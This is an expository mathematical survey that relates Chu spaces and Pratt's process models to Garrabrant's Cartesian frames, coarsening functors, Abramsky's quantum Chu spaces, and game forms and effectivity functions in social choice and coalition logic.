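The solid square and the hollow cube are examples of *higher-dimensional automata*, which Pratt introduced in 1991. They extend ordinary automata, which have only points and edges, with squares, cubes and so on. The dimension of a cell is the number of events in progress. Fahrenberg, Johansen and colleagues (2018) prove in *Sculptures in Concurrency* that three-letter Chu spaces cannot represent every acyclic automaton of this kind, although many researchers had believed they could. Three-letter Chu spaces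 that satisfy some natural conditions, such as containing every face of each cell, correspond exactly to the automata one can carve from a single cube by removing cells. In some other acyclic automata, the squares force several edges to represent the same event, and two distinct states then have the same entries for every event. A Chu space cannot include both states because each state is just its column of entries. Cycles are also difficult to represent because an event never returns to 0, so an action that can repeat without limit needs infinitely many rows.

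Recent papers keep the three values but often work with the cells directly. *Petri Nets and Higher-Dimensional Automata* (2025) gives each cell a list of its active events, and *Bisimulations and Modal Logics for Higher Dimensional Automata* (2026) classifies each event as not started, executing or terminated.

### A cancelled event

Suppose a customer pays (a) and receives either coffee (b) or tea (c). The customer may choose the drink after paying, which Pratt writes as a(b + c), or before paying, which he writes as ab + ac. With two letters, both processes have the columns 000, 100, 110 and 101. Adding T does not help, because it adds the same columns to both. Pratt's solution is another letter, ×, for an event that has been cancelled and can no longer happen. Leaving out T for simplicity, the late choice is:

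| | ready | paid | coffee | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | × |
| c | 0 | 0 | × | 1 |

The early choice is:

| | ready | paid for coffee | coffee | paid for tea | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | × | × |
| c | 0 | × | × | 0 | 1 |

Only the late choice has the column 100, in which the customer has paid and can still get either drink.

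The new letter × also makes it easy to see when a process has finished, since every event is then either 1 or ×. With two letters, a 0 can mean "not yet" or "never", and one has to check the other columns to tell which. But × records only choices that affect which events happen. If both b and c will happen and the choice concerns only their order, the matrix is the same whether the choice is made early or late.

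| Alphabet | Separates independence from mutual exclusion | Separates early from late choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | no | no |
| 0, T, 1 | yes | no |
| 0, 1, × | no | yes |
| 0, T, 1, × | yes | yes |

With all four letters, an event goes from 0 through T to 1, or from 0 straight to ×. It cannot go from T to ×, because an event that has started may already have had effects. Pratt suggests a fifth letter for aborted events but does not develop it.

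We return to two letters by deleting every column that contains T and replacing every × with 0. Replacing × applies a function to the alphabet, as does moving a frame to a less detailed set of worlds. Deleting columns is a different operation, which for a frame would mean assuming that the environment never chooses those columns.

### Combining processes

Let one process have events A and states X, and let another have events B and states Y, with no events in common. Pratt's main operations are then:

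| Operation | Events | States | Linear connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| parallel running | A + B | all pairs from X × Y | ⊕ |
| interaction | A × B | all crosswords built from X and Y | ⊗ |
| choice | A + B | a state of one process, with the other's events unstarted or cancelled | none |
| sequence | A + B | pairs in which the first process has finished or the second has not begun | none |

Running two processes in parallel corresponds to ⊕, the operation in which a frame's agent picks one of two games. The matrices are the same, but in a process nobody picks a row. All the events belong to the process together, so a state has to give a value to every event in A and every event in B, and it therefore consists of one state from each process. This correspondence holds only when the processes have separate events. Pratt also lets processes share events, in which case a process running in parallel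 with itself is the same process, whereas ⊕ would make two copies.

Choice does not match &. The events of a & b are pairs, so combining two one-event processes with & would give a single event instead of two alternatives. Choice requires a letter that means "not started", and sequence requires both that letter and letters that mean "finished". Parallel running and interaction work for any alphabet. *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions (2025)* uses the Chu construction to build models of BV, a logic that extends part of linear logic with a connective for sequence.

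Pratt's standard example of interaction is two trains, a and then b, that pass two stations, c and then d. The four events are the arrivals of each train at each station. Each train visits the stations in order and each station receives the trains in order, so two letters give six states. Train a reaches c first, then a reaches d and b reaches c independently, and finally b reaches d. Adding T gives thirteen states, which correspond to the relations between two time intervals in James Allen's interval algebra. One interval has endpoints a and b, the other has endpoints c and d, and T means that two endpoints coincide.

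### Comparison with Cartesian frames

Mathematically, events correspond to agent options and states to environment options, but the interpretations differ. An agent chooses one of its options, whereas events are not alternatives to one another. Pratt describes the events (rows) as all present simultaneously, while the process is in only one of its possible states (columns) at a time. He compares these states to possible worlds, and Gupta likewise represented a world as a set of events. A possible world is therefore a whole column for them, but a single cell in a frame. This is why two to four letters are enough for processes, while a frame needs a large set W, whose members may each describe an entire history.

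The dual, the tensor and the morphisms all carry over, and morphisms between processes preserve precedence. If (g, h) is a morphism and a precedes b in the source, then g(a) precedes g(b) in the target, because h would send any state that violated this to a source state that also violated it. For example, a morphism runs from the independent process to "a before b" and keeps both events as they are, since every column of the second matrix is also a column of the first. No morphism that keeps the events runs the other way, because the second matrix has no column 01 for h to send that state to. Garrabrant would describe the missing column in a frame as making the agent stronger, whereas in a process it constrains the order of events.

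Garrabrant's other concepts carry over less well. With two letters, if every event starts at 0 and can reach 1, each row contains both letters, so the only ensurable set is the whole alphabet. Observability also becomes trivial, because {1} is observable only if all the rows are identical. For any events a₀ and a₁, there must be an event that has happened whenever a₁ has, and only when a₀ has. This means a₀ has happened whenever a₁ has. The same must hold with a₀ and a₁ exchanged, so their rows are equal.

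Biextensional collapse merges two events that always happen exactly together, because their rows are identical. This can discard a distinction that matters for processes. Two synchronised machines are still separate machines, and Pratt, in arguing for a third letter, treats their behaviour as a case worth distinguishing.

Processes and Cartesian frames also represent time differently. A process moves from column to column over time, and the permitted moves come from an order on the letters, which is not part of the Chu space itself. In a frame, the worlds and policies already include whatever happens over time, and the columns are not stages. Abramsky's *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2018) identifies "extension in time" as the main thing that Chu spaces lack compared with coalgebras, which are models that specify how a system responds and which state it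 enters next. For example, his Chu space for a quantum system does not specify the state after a measurement. Coalgebras do, but in their standard form they have no counterpart to the backward half of a Chu morphism.

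## Changing the set of possible worlds

### Levels of description

The definition of a frame does not fix how much detail a possible world contains, so whoever builds a frame has to choose a set of worlds at some level of detail. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Amy, who has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch. One set may contain only one world in which she eats a sandwich, while a finer set contains two, one where she wears red socks and one where she wears yellow socks. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* contrasts a model of the universe at the subatomic level with a set of high-level descriptions of the same universe.

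The choice matters in decision theory, where Leonard Savage raised the problem of small worlds. People decide with a simplified model that leaves out most of what might be relevant, and the problem is how to ensure that the best act in that model would also be the best in a more detailed one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a precise way of moving between descriptions will help.

Let p: W → V be a function, and let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W. The frame p°(C) over V has the same agent and environment options, and its evaluation map is

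a ⋆ e = p(a · e).

We replace each entry w of the matrix with p(w). If p is surjective, it is a *coarsening*, and each member of V corresponds to the neighbourhood of worlds in W that p sends to it. A proposition is true in a coarse world if it is true throughout the corresponding neighbourhood, and unsettled if it is true in only part of it.

If (g, h) satisfies the adjointness condition over W, applying p to both sides shows that it also satisfies the condition over V. So p° is a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V) that leaves morphisms unchanged. New morphisms can also appear. Two one-cell frames with different entries have no morphism between them over W, but their images under p° do if p maps both entries to the same element of V.

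In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment determines what is available:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

This frame has no duplicate rows or columns. Now let p send each snack to the agent's enjoyment of it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The rows become 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 2, 2, so the columns merge in pairs:

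| | only fruit | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The small frame is enough to show that asking is never worse. This works because the agent's utility depends only on the coarse world, so each cell has the same utility before and after the change. If the agent preferred apples to oranges, no utility function on {2, 3} could express that preference. The functor makes Savage's problem precise, but using it still requires knowing which details affect the agent's utility.

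### What survives coarsening

In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post of his series, Garrabrant works out which parts of the theory are compatible with p°. Transposing a matrix and replacing its entries can be done in either order with the same result, so p°(C*) = p°(C)*. Every entry of C ⊕ D or C & D is an entry of C or D, so p° preserves these operations too.

It also preserves biextensional equivalence, since duplicate rows and columns remain duplicates. But frames that are not equivalent over W may become equivalent over V. For example, the frame for the walker who thinks of red or green has four different rows when the worlds include the thought, but only two after p removes it.

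A set T of coarse worlds is ensurable in p°(C) if and only if p⁻¹(T), the set of detailed worlds that p sends into T, is ensurable in C. This is because p(a · e) is in T exactly when a · e is in p⁻¹(T). The only guarantees lost are those about sets that are not p⁻¹(T) for any T. For example, if p removes the weather from the umbrella worlds, the blind and sighted walkers can both still ensure "umbrella" and "no umbrella", but the sighted walker's guarantee that the umbrella will match the rain has no counterpart in V.

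### The coarse vote

The tensor does not survive coarsening. When the worlds record every ballot, the team of Jack and Kate is exactly Luke's environment. Suppose instead that they record only whether the party takes place, which requires at least two votes. Jack's frame then collapses to three columns:

| | others against | others split | others in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack for | no party | party | party |
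| Jack against | no party | no party | party |

Kate's frame is the same with the names exchanged. Each column of the two frames' tensor is a 2 × 2 grid of outcomes. When one voter's vote is fixed, the outcomes of the other's two votes must match one of these three columns. This rules out only the grids in which, for some fixed vote, the other voter prevents the party by voting for it and causes it by voting against it. Exactly six grids remain. In the table, Y means that the party takes place and N means that it does not.

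| | never | both needed | Jack decides | Kate decides | one is enough | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both for | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| only Jack for | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
| only Kate for | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y |
| both against | N | N | N | N | N | Y |

The real vote produces only two of these columns, "both needed" when Luke votes against and "one is enough" when he votes in favour. The other four change what Jack and Kate can do. Together they form a majority, so in the real vote they can ensure the party or prevent it. In the tensor of the coarse frames they can do neither, because one column contains only N and another contains only Y.

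Garrabrant explains the extra columns with a different voting rule. After the vote, a coin decides whether the majority wins or one of the three voters becomes dictator. Under this rule, all six columns can occur. For instance, if Luke becomes dictator and votes against the party, it doesn't happen, whatever Jack and Kate do. Yet the coarse frames of Jack and Kate are equivalent to those under majority rule, so no operation that respects equivalence could compute the right team from these two frames under both rules. The coarsened real team is only one of the sub-tensors of these two frames.

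The error always has the same direction, because p° can add morphisms but never removes any. The environment options of C ⊗ D are morphisms, so if we coarsen two frames before combining them, the team faces at least as many environments as if we had combined them first, and it can never ensure more. For ⊸ and ⅋, the morphisms are agent options, so coarsening first can give the agent options that it doesn't really have.

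### The machine that tests for primes

An agent can observe a fact if it can carry out any policy that depends on that fact. Garrabrant's example in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* is an AI system that receives a number and has to say whether the number is prime. The system can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also give a fixed answer, either without thinking, which keeps it cold, or while wasting energy.

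Each world has three letters. The first is P if the number is prime and N if not, the second is A for an accurate answer or I for an inaccurate one, and the third is H for hot or C for cold.

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| think, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| think, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime" | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime" | PIC | NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
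| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

Let p delete the third letter. The last two rows then duplicate the two before them, and the frame collapses to four rows: PA, NA; PI, NI; PA, NI; and PI, NA. These rows contain every combination of an entry from the first column with one from the second, so the machine can observe whether the number is prime.

In the detailed description, the agent cannot observe whether the number is prime. To do so, it would need a policy of saying "prime" without thinking when the number is prime and "not prime" without thinking when it isn't. That policy's row would be PAC, NAC, which means the machine always answers correctly and stays cold, but the matrix has no such row.

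If p⁻¹(T) is observable in C, then T is observable in p°(C), because the option that carries out the conditional policy over W also carries it out over V. The converse fails because p can map two different worlds in W to the same world in V.

The machine can't observe primality in the detailed description because it has too many options. If we delete the two cold rows, the remaining four give every combination of hot results, and the machine can observe primality. An agent never loses an ensurable set by gaining an option, but it can lose an observation, as the machine does here by gaining the ability to answer without thinking.

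### Observation depends on the description

What an agent can observe therefore depends on the agent, the fact, and how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant explains that a machine that has tested the number differs internally from one that has not, and a description that includes this difference makes the two distinguishable.

The sighted walker has the same difficulty if the worlds record whether the walker looked out of the window. Suppose the walker can also decide without looking. To observe rain, the walker would need an option that leads to carrying the umbrella *without having looked* if it rains and leaving it at home *without having looked* if the sun shines, but no such option exists. If the worlds recorded every trace of thinking and perceiving, agents that can also act blindly would observe very little.

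A very coarse description creates the opposite problem. If we delete the umbrella from the blind walker's worlds and keep only the weather, both rows become "rain, sun" and merge into one. The blind walker can now observe the rain, but only because nothing the walker does makes any difference. To match the ordinary meaning of "observe", a description has to include the effects of the agent's choices but leave out the side effects of making them. The theory has no rule for finding this level of detail.

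Garrabrant has wondered whether coarse observation is related to learning over time. Suppose one player picks the first and third digits of a number, and another picks the second digit between those two choices. The first player can use the second digit only when choosing the third. Garrabrant models this by moving the choice of the first digit into the environment. The remaining agent can then observe the second digit. A reader replied that the prime-testing machine does not fit this pattern. Moving a choice into the environment leaves the image of the frame unchanged. But one can also remove the information about heat by replacing each cold world with its hot counterpart, which deletes the cold worlds from the image. The machine's gain in observability therefore cannot come from moving part of its choice into the environment.

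### From coarse worlds to detailed ones

One could go from V back to W by choosing a function q: V → W that selects a detailed world from each neighbourhood. There are usually several such functions. In the snack example, q could map 2 to an orange or an apple. Garrabrant avoids the choice by building a functor from a whole frame.

Let R = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W whose agent options are the coarse worlds. The functor R° sends a frame (B, F, ⋆) over V to the frame (B, F × E, ⋄) over W, where

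b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

The options b and f first produce a coarse world. This world is then an agent option in R, where e determines the details. On morphisms, R° sends (g, h) to (g, h′), where h′(f, e) = (h(f), e).

To invert a coarsening p, let the environment options of R be all the functions q: V → W such that p(q(v)) = v for every v, and let v · q = q(v). At least one such q exists because p is surjective (for infinite sets, this again uses the axiom of choice). If we refine a frame D over V with R° and then coarsen the result, the entry for b and (f, q) is

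p(q(b ⋆ f)) = b ⋆ f.

This is the matrix of D with one copy of each column for every q. So p°(R°(D)) ≃ D, which means that R° is an inverse of p° up to biextensional equivalence if we refine first.

The small snack frame has two possible functions q, since 2 can become an orange or an apple but 3 can only become chocolate. Refining the frame gives the four columns (orange, orange), (apple, apple), (chocolate, orange) and (chocolate, apple), which are exactly the columns of the original frame.

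Coarsening a frame and then refining it doesn't usually recover the original frame. If we remove the weather from the blind walker's frame, it collapses to one column with the entries "umbrella" and "no umbrella". Each entry can become a rainy or a sunny world, so there are four functions q, and the refined frame has four columns. This refined frame is the sum of the two committed walkers' frames, whereas the blind walker's frame is only a sub-sum of them.

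The refined agent has no control over the restored details. When we refine the coarse frame of the prime-testing machine, the environment determines whether the machine gets hot. The original machine could ensure that it stayed cold by answering without thinking, but the refined one cannot. Because the environment controls the details and the agent does not, R° does not generally preserve duals. It preserves & but not ⊕, because refining after forming a sum applies one choice of details to both games, whereas refining first gives each game its own choice.

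Garrabrant also uses these functors to define *subagents*, such as the members of a team. Let D be the team's frame, and let Z be a frame whose "worlds" are the team's options. In Z, one member is the agent and the rest of the team is the environment. In D°(Z), this member is still the agent, but the environment includes both the rest of the team and the team's environment. Garrabrant and colleagues define C to be a subagent of D if C ≃ D°(Z) for some Z. For the team of Jack and Kate with every ballot recorded, let Z have Jack's votes as its rows and Kate's as its columns. D°(Z) is then Jack's original frame, with two rows for his votes and four columns for the combinations of Kate's and Luke's votes.

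### Probabilities with two or three values

Coarsening sometimes adds morphisms. Abramsky studied whether it does for his Chu spaces of quantum systems. Each column is a yes-or-no question and corresponds to a closed subspace S of the Hilbert space. Each entry is the probability of the answer "yes" in state ψ, which is ‖P_S ψ‖² / ‖ψ‖², where P_S is the projection onto S.

Abramsky first proves that every morphism between these spaces with a one-to-one forward function comes from a unitary or antiunitary map. A *unitary* map is a linear bijection that preserves inner products, and an *antiunitary* map does the same up to complex conjugation. Physicists use unitary maps to describe how a system evolves and antiunitary maps for symmetries such as time reversal, so these morphisms are the right ones for physics. The result holds for Hilbert spaces of more than two dimensions, after the biextensional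 collapse, and the map is unique up to a complex factor of absolute value 1.

The proof relies on a theorem by the physicist Eugene Wigner about maps that preserve orthogonality, but it uses the adjointness condition to show that the map reaches every vector. Suppose the map missed a vector ψ. Then no state would go to a multiple of ψ, so the backward function would have to send the question "is the state a multiple of ψ?" to a question whose answer is never certain to be "yes". The only such question is the zero subspace, for which the probability of "yes" is always 0. So ψ would be orthogonal to every vector in the image of the map. But adding a non-zero vector from the image to ψ gives another missed vector that is not orthogonal to the image, a contradiction.

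Does one need exact probabilities for this result? A function from the interval [0, 1] to a smaller set of values induces the same kind of functor as p. A one-to-one function would add no morphisms, but no function from the interval to a finite set is one-to-one, so Abramsky had to check the possible reductions separately:

| Reduction | Probability 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Probability 1 | Adds morphisms? |
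|---|---|---|---|---|
| possibly yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| definitely yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| three values | no | maybe | yes | no |

With only two values, a map can satisfy the adjointness condition without being a symmetry. One example is the map that doubles the first coordinate of a three-dimensional space, which changes angles. With "definitely yes", a cell records only whether a vector lies in a subspace, and the map satisfies the condition if the backward function sends each subspace to its preimage. With "possibly yes", a cell records only whether a vector is orthogonal to a subspace, and the map satisfies the condition with a different backward function.

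With three values, a single backward function must send each subspace to its preimage, and the map must also preserve orthogonality. The doubling map does not, since it sends the orthogonal vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), which are not orthogonal. Three values are enough in general, because Abramsky's proof uses only whether a vector is in a subspace, orthogonal to it, or neither.

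In his paper on coalgebras, Abramsky starts from a richer model, in which a cell also contains the state that follows a "yes" answer. A functor that discards this state gives back the Chu space, and he uses this functor to extend the result about symmetries to coalgebras. He left open whether some less standard reduction to two values would keep the morphisms exact. He suggests that if none does, three-valued logic would have an unexpected role in the foundations of quantum mechanics.

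## Comparison with game forms and effectivity functions

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) introduced the *game form*, a game without utilities attached to its outcomes, in social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. A game form is nearly the same object as a Cartesian frame, and the term was in use six years before Chu's construction appeared in print.

### Game forms

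A game form has n players, a non-empty set Sᵢ of strategies for each player, a set X of outcomes, and a function g: S₁ × … × Sₙ → X. A two-player game form is a Cartesian frame over X in which the first player's strategies are the agent options, the second player's are the environment options, and g is the evaluation map. The only formal difference is that a frame may have no agent options or no environment options. Game forms therefore exclude null, 0 (the unit of ⊕) and ⊤ (the unit of &).

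Gibbard separated the rules from the preferences to hold a voting system fixed while the voters' preferences varied. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, recommends game forms as models of electoral systems and constitutions for the same reason. Gibbard's theorem concerns *straightforward* game forms, in which every player, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best against anything the others do. Any such game form with three or more possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can force any one of them.

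The sighted frame has four outcomes and no dictator, so by the theorem it cannot be straightforward. The walker always has a best policy, which is to pick the better of the two available worlds in each kind of weather. But suppose we assign the weather preferences that rank ur and ns above the other two worlds. Rain is then the better reply to "carry" and sun the better reply to "don't carry", so neither is best against every policy.

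A game form with n players contains 2ⁿ frames, one for each *coalition*, or set of players. The rows are the coalition's joint strategies, and the columns are the joint strategies of everyone else. Complementary coalitions have dual frames. The frame for the coalition of all players has one column, and the frame for the empty coalition has one row.

Teams are easier to handle with game forms than with Cartesian frames. In the vote where the worlds record only whether the party takes place, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames includes columns that never occur in the real vote. The three-player game form gives the coalition of Jack and Kate only the two columns that do occur, because it records which player makes which choice, whereas Jack's frame treats Kate and Luke together as the environment. However, a game form needs a fixed list of players from the start.

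### Alpha and beta

An *effectivity function* records only whether each coalition T can force the final outcome to lie in each set S of outcomes. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, used these functions to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a committee.

"Can force" has two readings. A coalition is *alpha-effective* for S if it has a joint strategy that leads into S against every reply. It is *beta-effective* for S if, for every joint strategy of the others, it has some reply that leads into S. For the agent of a frame C = (A, E, ·), the definitions are:

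- alpha: there is an a ∈ A such that, for all e ∈ E, a · e ∈ S
- beta: for every e ∈ E, there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∈ S

Alpha-effectivity matches the definition of an ensurable set. It implies beta-effectivity, since an option that works against every environment is a successful reply to each one. The converse fails in the two-box search frame. The searcher is beta-effective for {found}, because wherever the prize is, opening that box finds it. But the searcher cannot ensure {found}, because no single option works for both locations.

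The sets for which an agent is beta-effective are those it could ensure if it saw the environment's option before choosing. The umbrella frames illustrate this, because the sighted walker is the blind walker with that advantage:

| Frame | Alpha-effective sets | Beta-effective sets |
|---|---|---|
| Blind walker | 7 | 9 |
| Sighted walker | 9 | 9 |
| Searcher, two boxes | 1 | 3 |
| Bystander to the search | 1 | 1 |

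The two sets that the blind walker gains are "the umbrella matches the rain" and its opposite. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) gives the same example with clothes. Two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. If they choose simultaneously, neither can force the shirts to match. The second person can force a match if they see the first person's shirt before choosing, so choosing in sequence gives the second person more than the right to choose a shirt.

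The two notions are also dual, since the agent is beta-effective for S exactly when the environment is not alpha-effective for the complement of S. A morphism from C to D carries the agent's alpha-effective sets forward and the environment's backward, so it also carries the agent's beta-effective sets forward. This gives a second proof that there is no morphism from the searcher to the bystander, even though the two have the same alpha-effective sets.

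A two-player game form is *tight* if alpha and beta agree, meaning that for every set S, either the first player can force S or the second can force its complement. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. According to Abdou (1995), a finite two-player game form has a Nash equilibrium for every choice of preferences if and only if it is tight. The sighted frame is tight, but the search frame is not. If the searcher wants to find the prize and a hider wants the opposite, the search frame has no equilibrium, because whoever is losing can always win by switching to the other side.

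Peleg gives the corresponding argument for the shirts. Suppose the first person wants the shirts to differ, the second wants them to match, and they match in some equilibrium. The second person cannot force a match, so the first would switch to a strategy that makes the shirts differ. The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium in which they differ. The argument uses only the effectivity function, so it covers every game form with these powers.

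### Two boxes and three

For two players, then, the effectivity function determines whether a Nash equilibrium always exists. *Nash and strongly consistent two-player game forms* (1995) points out that it does not determine whether a strong equilibrium always exists, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which the two players also cannot both gain by changing their strategies together.

Morphisms depend on more than effectivity as well. Consider a search with three boxes:

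| | prize in 1 | prize in 2 | prize in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open 1 | found | not found | not found |
| open 2 | not found | found | not found |
| open 3 | not found | not found | found |

Every row and every column contains both worlds, as in the two-box frame. In both frames, the searcher and the environment can each force only W, and each is beta-effective for every non-empty set. The two frames therefore have the same effectivity functions under either reading. But they are not equivalent, because both are biextensional and they differ in size.

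No morphism connects them in either direction. In both cases, the adjointness condition requires that

a = h(f) if and only if g(a) = f,

where a and f now stand for the numbers of boxes.

There is no morphism (g, h) from the two-box frame to the three-box frame. The function g sends the two boxes to at most two of the three, so it misses some box f. Since g(a) = f never holds, h(f) would have to differ from both boxes in the two-box frame, but h(f) must be one of them.

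The function g goes from three boxes to two, so it must send two different boxes, a and a′, to the same box f. Then h(f) would have to equal both a and a′.

The first proof fails to find a column in which both boxes are empty, and the second fails to find a column in which two boxes contain a prize. Van Benthem's characterisation of the statements that survive morphisms gives the same result. "There are two rows such that every column has the prize in at least one of them" is true only with two boxes. "There are three rows such that no column has the prize in more than one of them" is true only with three. (With two boxes, two of the three rows would have to be the same, and that row finds the prize in some column.)

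We can also describe inclusion of powers using morphisms. For each row a of a frame C, let R_a be the set of worlds in that row, and let C′ be the sum of the one-row frames 1_{R_a}. C′ has one column for each way of choosing one world independently from every R_a. Since the sum is a coproduct, a morphism from C′ to D exists exactly when there is one from each 1_{R_a} to D. These morphisms exist exactly when every R_a is ensurable in D, that is, when every ensurable set of C is ensurable in D.

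Inclusion of powers is therefore equivalent to the existence of a morphism from C′ rather than from C. For the two-box search, C′ has four columns because it adds one with a prize in both boxes and one with a prize in neither.

### Exact outcomes

Effectivity functions can also be too coarse for game theorists. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, study a finer notion. An *actual power* of a coalition is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once the coalition has fixed its joint action. For the agent of a frame, the actual powers are the sets R_a, and the ensurable sets are their supersets.

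Chen and colleagues give the example of a warehouse gate controlled by two robots. Robot a can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b. In a second scenario, the gate closes whenever a delegates, whatever b chooses. Every coalition has the same alpha powers in both scenarios, since a can force the gate open or closed in either. But a has the actual power {open, closed}, which leaves the decision to b, only in the first scenario. Chen and colleagues mention a logic that needs this distinction. Its formulas express that a coalition can guarantee one thing while leaving the others able to bring about certain alternatives.

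Written as frames, the scenarios are:

| | b opens | b closes | | b opens (broken) | b closes (broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a opens | open | open | | open | open |
| a closes | closed | closed | | closed | closed |
| a delegates | open | closed | | closed | closed |

The broken version collapses to ⊥, with two rows and one column, while the working version has no duplicate rows or columns. The frames are not equivalent, but there are morphisms in both directions. The morphism from the broken version to the working one keeps "a opens" and "a closes" and ignores what b does. The morphism in the other direction fixes b's action and sends each row to its outcome. On Garrabrant's strength reading, the ability to delegate therefore adds nothing.

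Actual powers thus distinguish two frames that are equally strong, but they do not distinguish the two-box search from the three-box search, because every row and every column in both leaves both outcomes possible. Neither comparing actual powers nor checking for morphisms is finer than the other. Actual powers are compared exactly, one row at a time, while the existence of a morphism depends on how rows fit together but allows one party to ignore some of its options.

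Chen and colleagues also drop, in every combination, three assumptions of the standard models: that every coalition has an available action, that separate coalitions can combine their actions freely, and that a full set of actions determines one outcome. This gives eight classes of model, and they characterise the actual powers in each for two agents. A frame with at least one row and one column satisfies all three assumptions. For such frames, their theorem implies that two non-empty families of non-empty sets are the actual powers of an agent and its environment exactly when the families cover the same worlds and every set in one family shares a world with every set in the other.

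The second assumption caused the trouble in Newcomb's problem. A table with some cells marked "not possible" belongs to one of these wider classes, in which some joint actions are unavailable.

### Which powers come from a game form

Another example from Gibbard, which Peleg analyses, shows how the powers of several people interact. Angelina can marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single, and nobody has to marry against their will. Angelina alone can force the outcome "single". Edwin alone can only rule out his own marriage, so he can force the outcome into {single, judge}. The judge can likewise force it into {single, Edwin}. Together, Edwin and the judge can force "single", the only outcome in both sets.

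The last step is an instance of *superadditivity*: if two disjoint coalitions can force S and T respectively, together they can force S ∩ T. Effectivity functions that come from game forms always have this property, because the two coalitions can play their strategies at the same time. They are also *monotonic*: a coalition that can force S can force every superset of S.

Peleg proves that an effectivity function is the alpha-effectivity function of some game form in which every outcome can occur if and only if it is superadditive and monotonic. His definition of an effectivity function already requires that every coalition can force the set of all outcomes, that no coalition can force the empty set, that the empty coalition can force only the set of all outcomes, and that all players together can force any non-empty set. Hervé Moulin had proved the result for finite sets of outcomes in 1983,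 and Peleg's proof covers infinite ones.

The proof constructs the game form. Each player's strategy has three parts:

- a coalition that includes the player, with a set that the coalition is supposed to be able to force
- a number from 1 to n
- a rule that picks one outcome from every non-empty set.

If all members of a coalition name that coalition and the same set, the outcome must lie in that set. By superadditivity, these binding sets have an outcome in common. The sum of the numbers modulo n selects a player, and that player's rule picks the outcome from the intersection.

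A coalition can force any set it is supposed to force if all its members name that set. To see that it cannot force more, let S be a set that coalition T is not supposed to force. The players outside T all name their own coalition with the set of all outcomes, which restricts nothing, and one of them picks a number that gets that player selected. Whatever the members of T have named, the remaining intersection is a set that T is supposed to be able to force. By monotonicity, this set cannot lie inside S, so it contains an outcome outside S that the selected player can pick.

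This construction recovers the powers but not the original game. From the powers in the two-box search, it gives each player 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies instead of the original two. In *On effectivity functions of game forms* (2009), Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues note that the number of strategies can be doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function, and give a construction in which it is only linear.

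For two players, Peleg's conditions simplify. Suppose two families of subsets of W each contain W, exclude the empty set, and are closed under supersets. They are the ensurable sets of an agent and its environment, in some frame whose image is W, exactly when every set in one family intersects every set in the other. This intersection condition is necessary because a row and a column always share a cell.

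No condition remains if we consider only the agent. Given any such family, we can build a matrix with a row for each set S in the family and a column for each world w. The entry is w if w is in S, and otherwise some fixed member of S. The row for S then contains exactly the worlds in S, so the agent can ensure the sets in the family and no others. A theory of only what a single agent can ensure would therefore have almost no structure, which is one reason to keep the matrix.

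### Coalition logic and infinite sets of outcomes

Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) brought alpha-effectivity from social choice theory into logic. In his models, each state has a game whose outcome is the next state. By 2001 he had developed this into *coalition logic*, in which the formula [T]φ means that coalition T can force φ to be true in the next state.

The semantics can use either games or effectivity functions, provided we know which effectivity functions come from games. Pauly's answer was the *playable* ones. An effectivity function is playable if it is monotonic and superadditive, every coalition can force the set of all outcomes, no coalition can force the empty set, and all players together can force the complement of any set that the empty coalition cannot force. Unlike Peleg, Pauly did not assume that every outcome can occur.

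Every game has a playable effectivity function, but Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013), in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, found that some playable functions on infinite sets of outcomes do not come from any game. In their example, the outcomes are the natural numbers and there is one player, who can force exactly the infinite sets. The empty coalition can force exactly the sets that omit only finitely many numbers. This function is playable, but no game has it, because each of the player's strategies would lead to a single outcome n and so force the finite set {n}.

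Pauly's proof used a construction much like Peleg's. The mistake concerns the empty coalition, which has no members to name the sets it can force. So a player's rule can pick an outcome that the empty coalition should exclude. In the counterexample, the player can name the set of all numbers and use a rule that picks 1 from it.

Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a condition. A playable function is *truly playable* if there is a smallest set that the empty coalition can force. In a game, this is the set of all outcomes that can occur. For a frame, it is the frame's image. Equivalently, a playable function is truly playable if, whenever all players together can force a set S, they can force some single outcome in S. The truly playable functions are exactly those that come from games.

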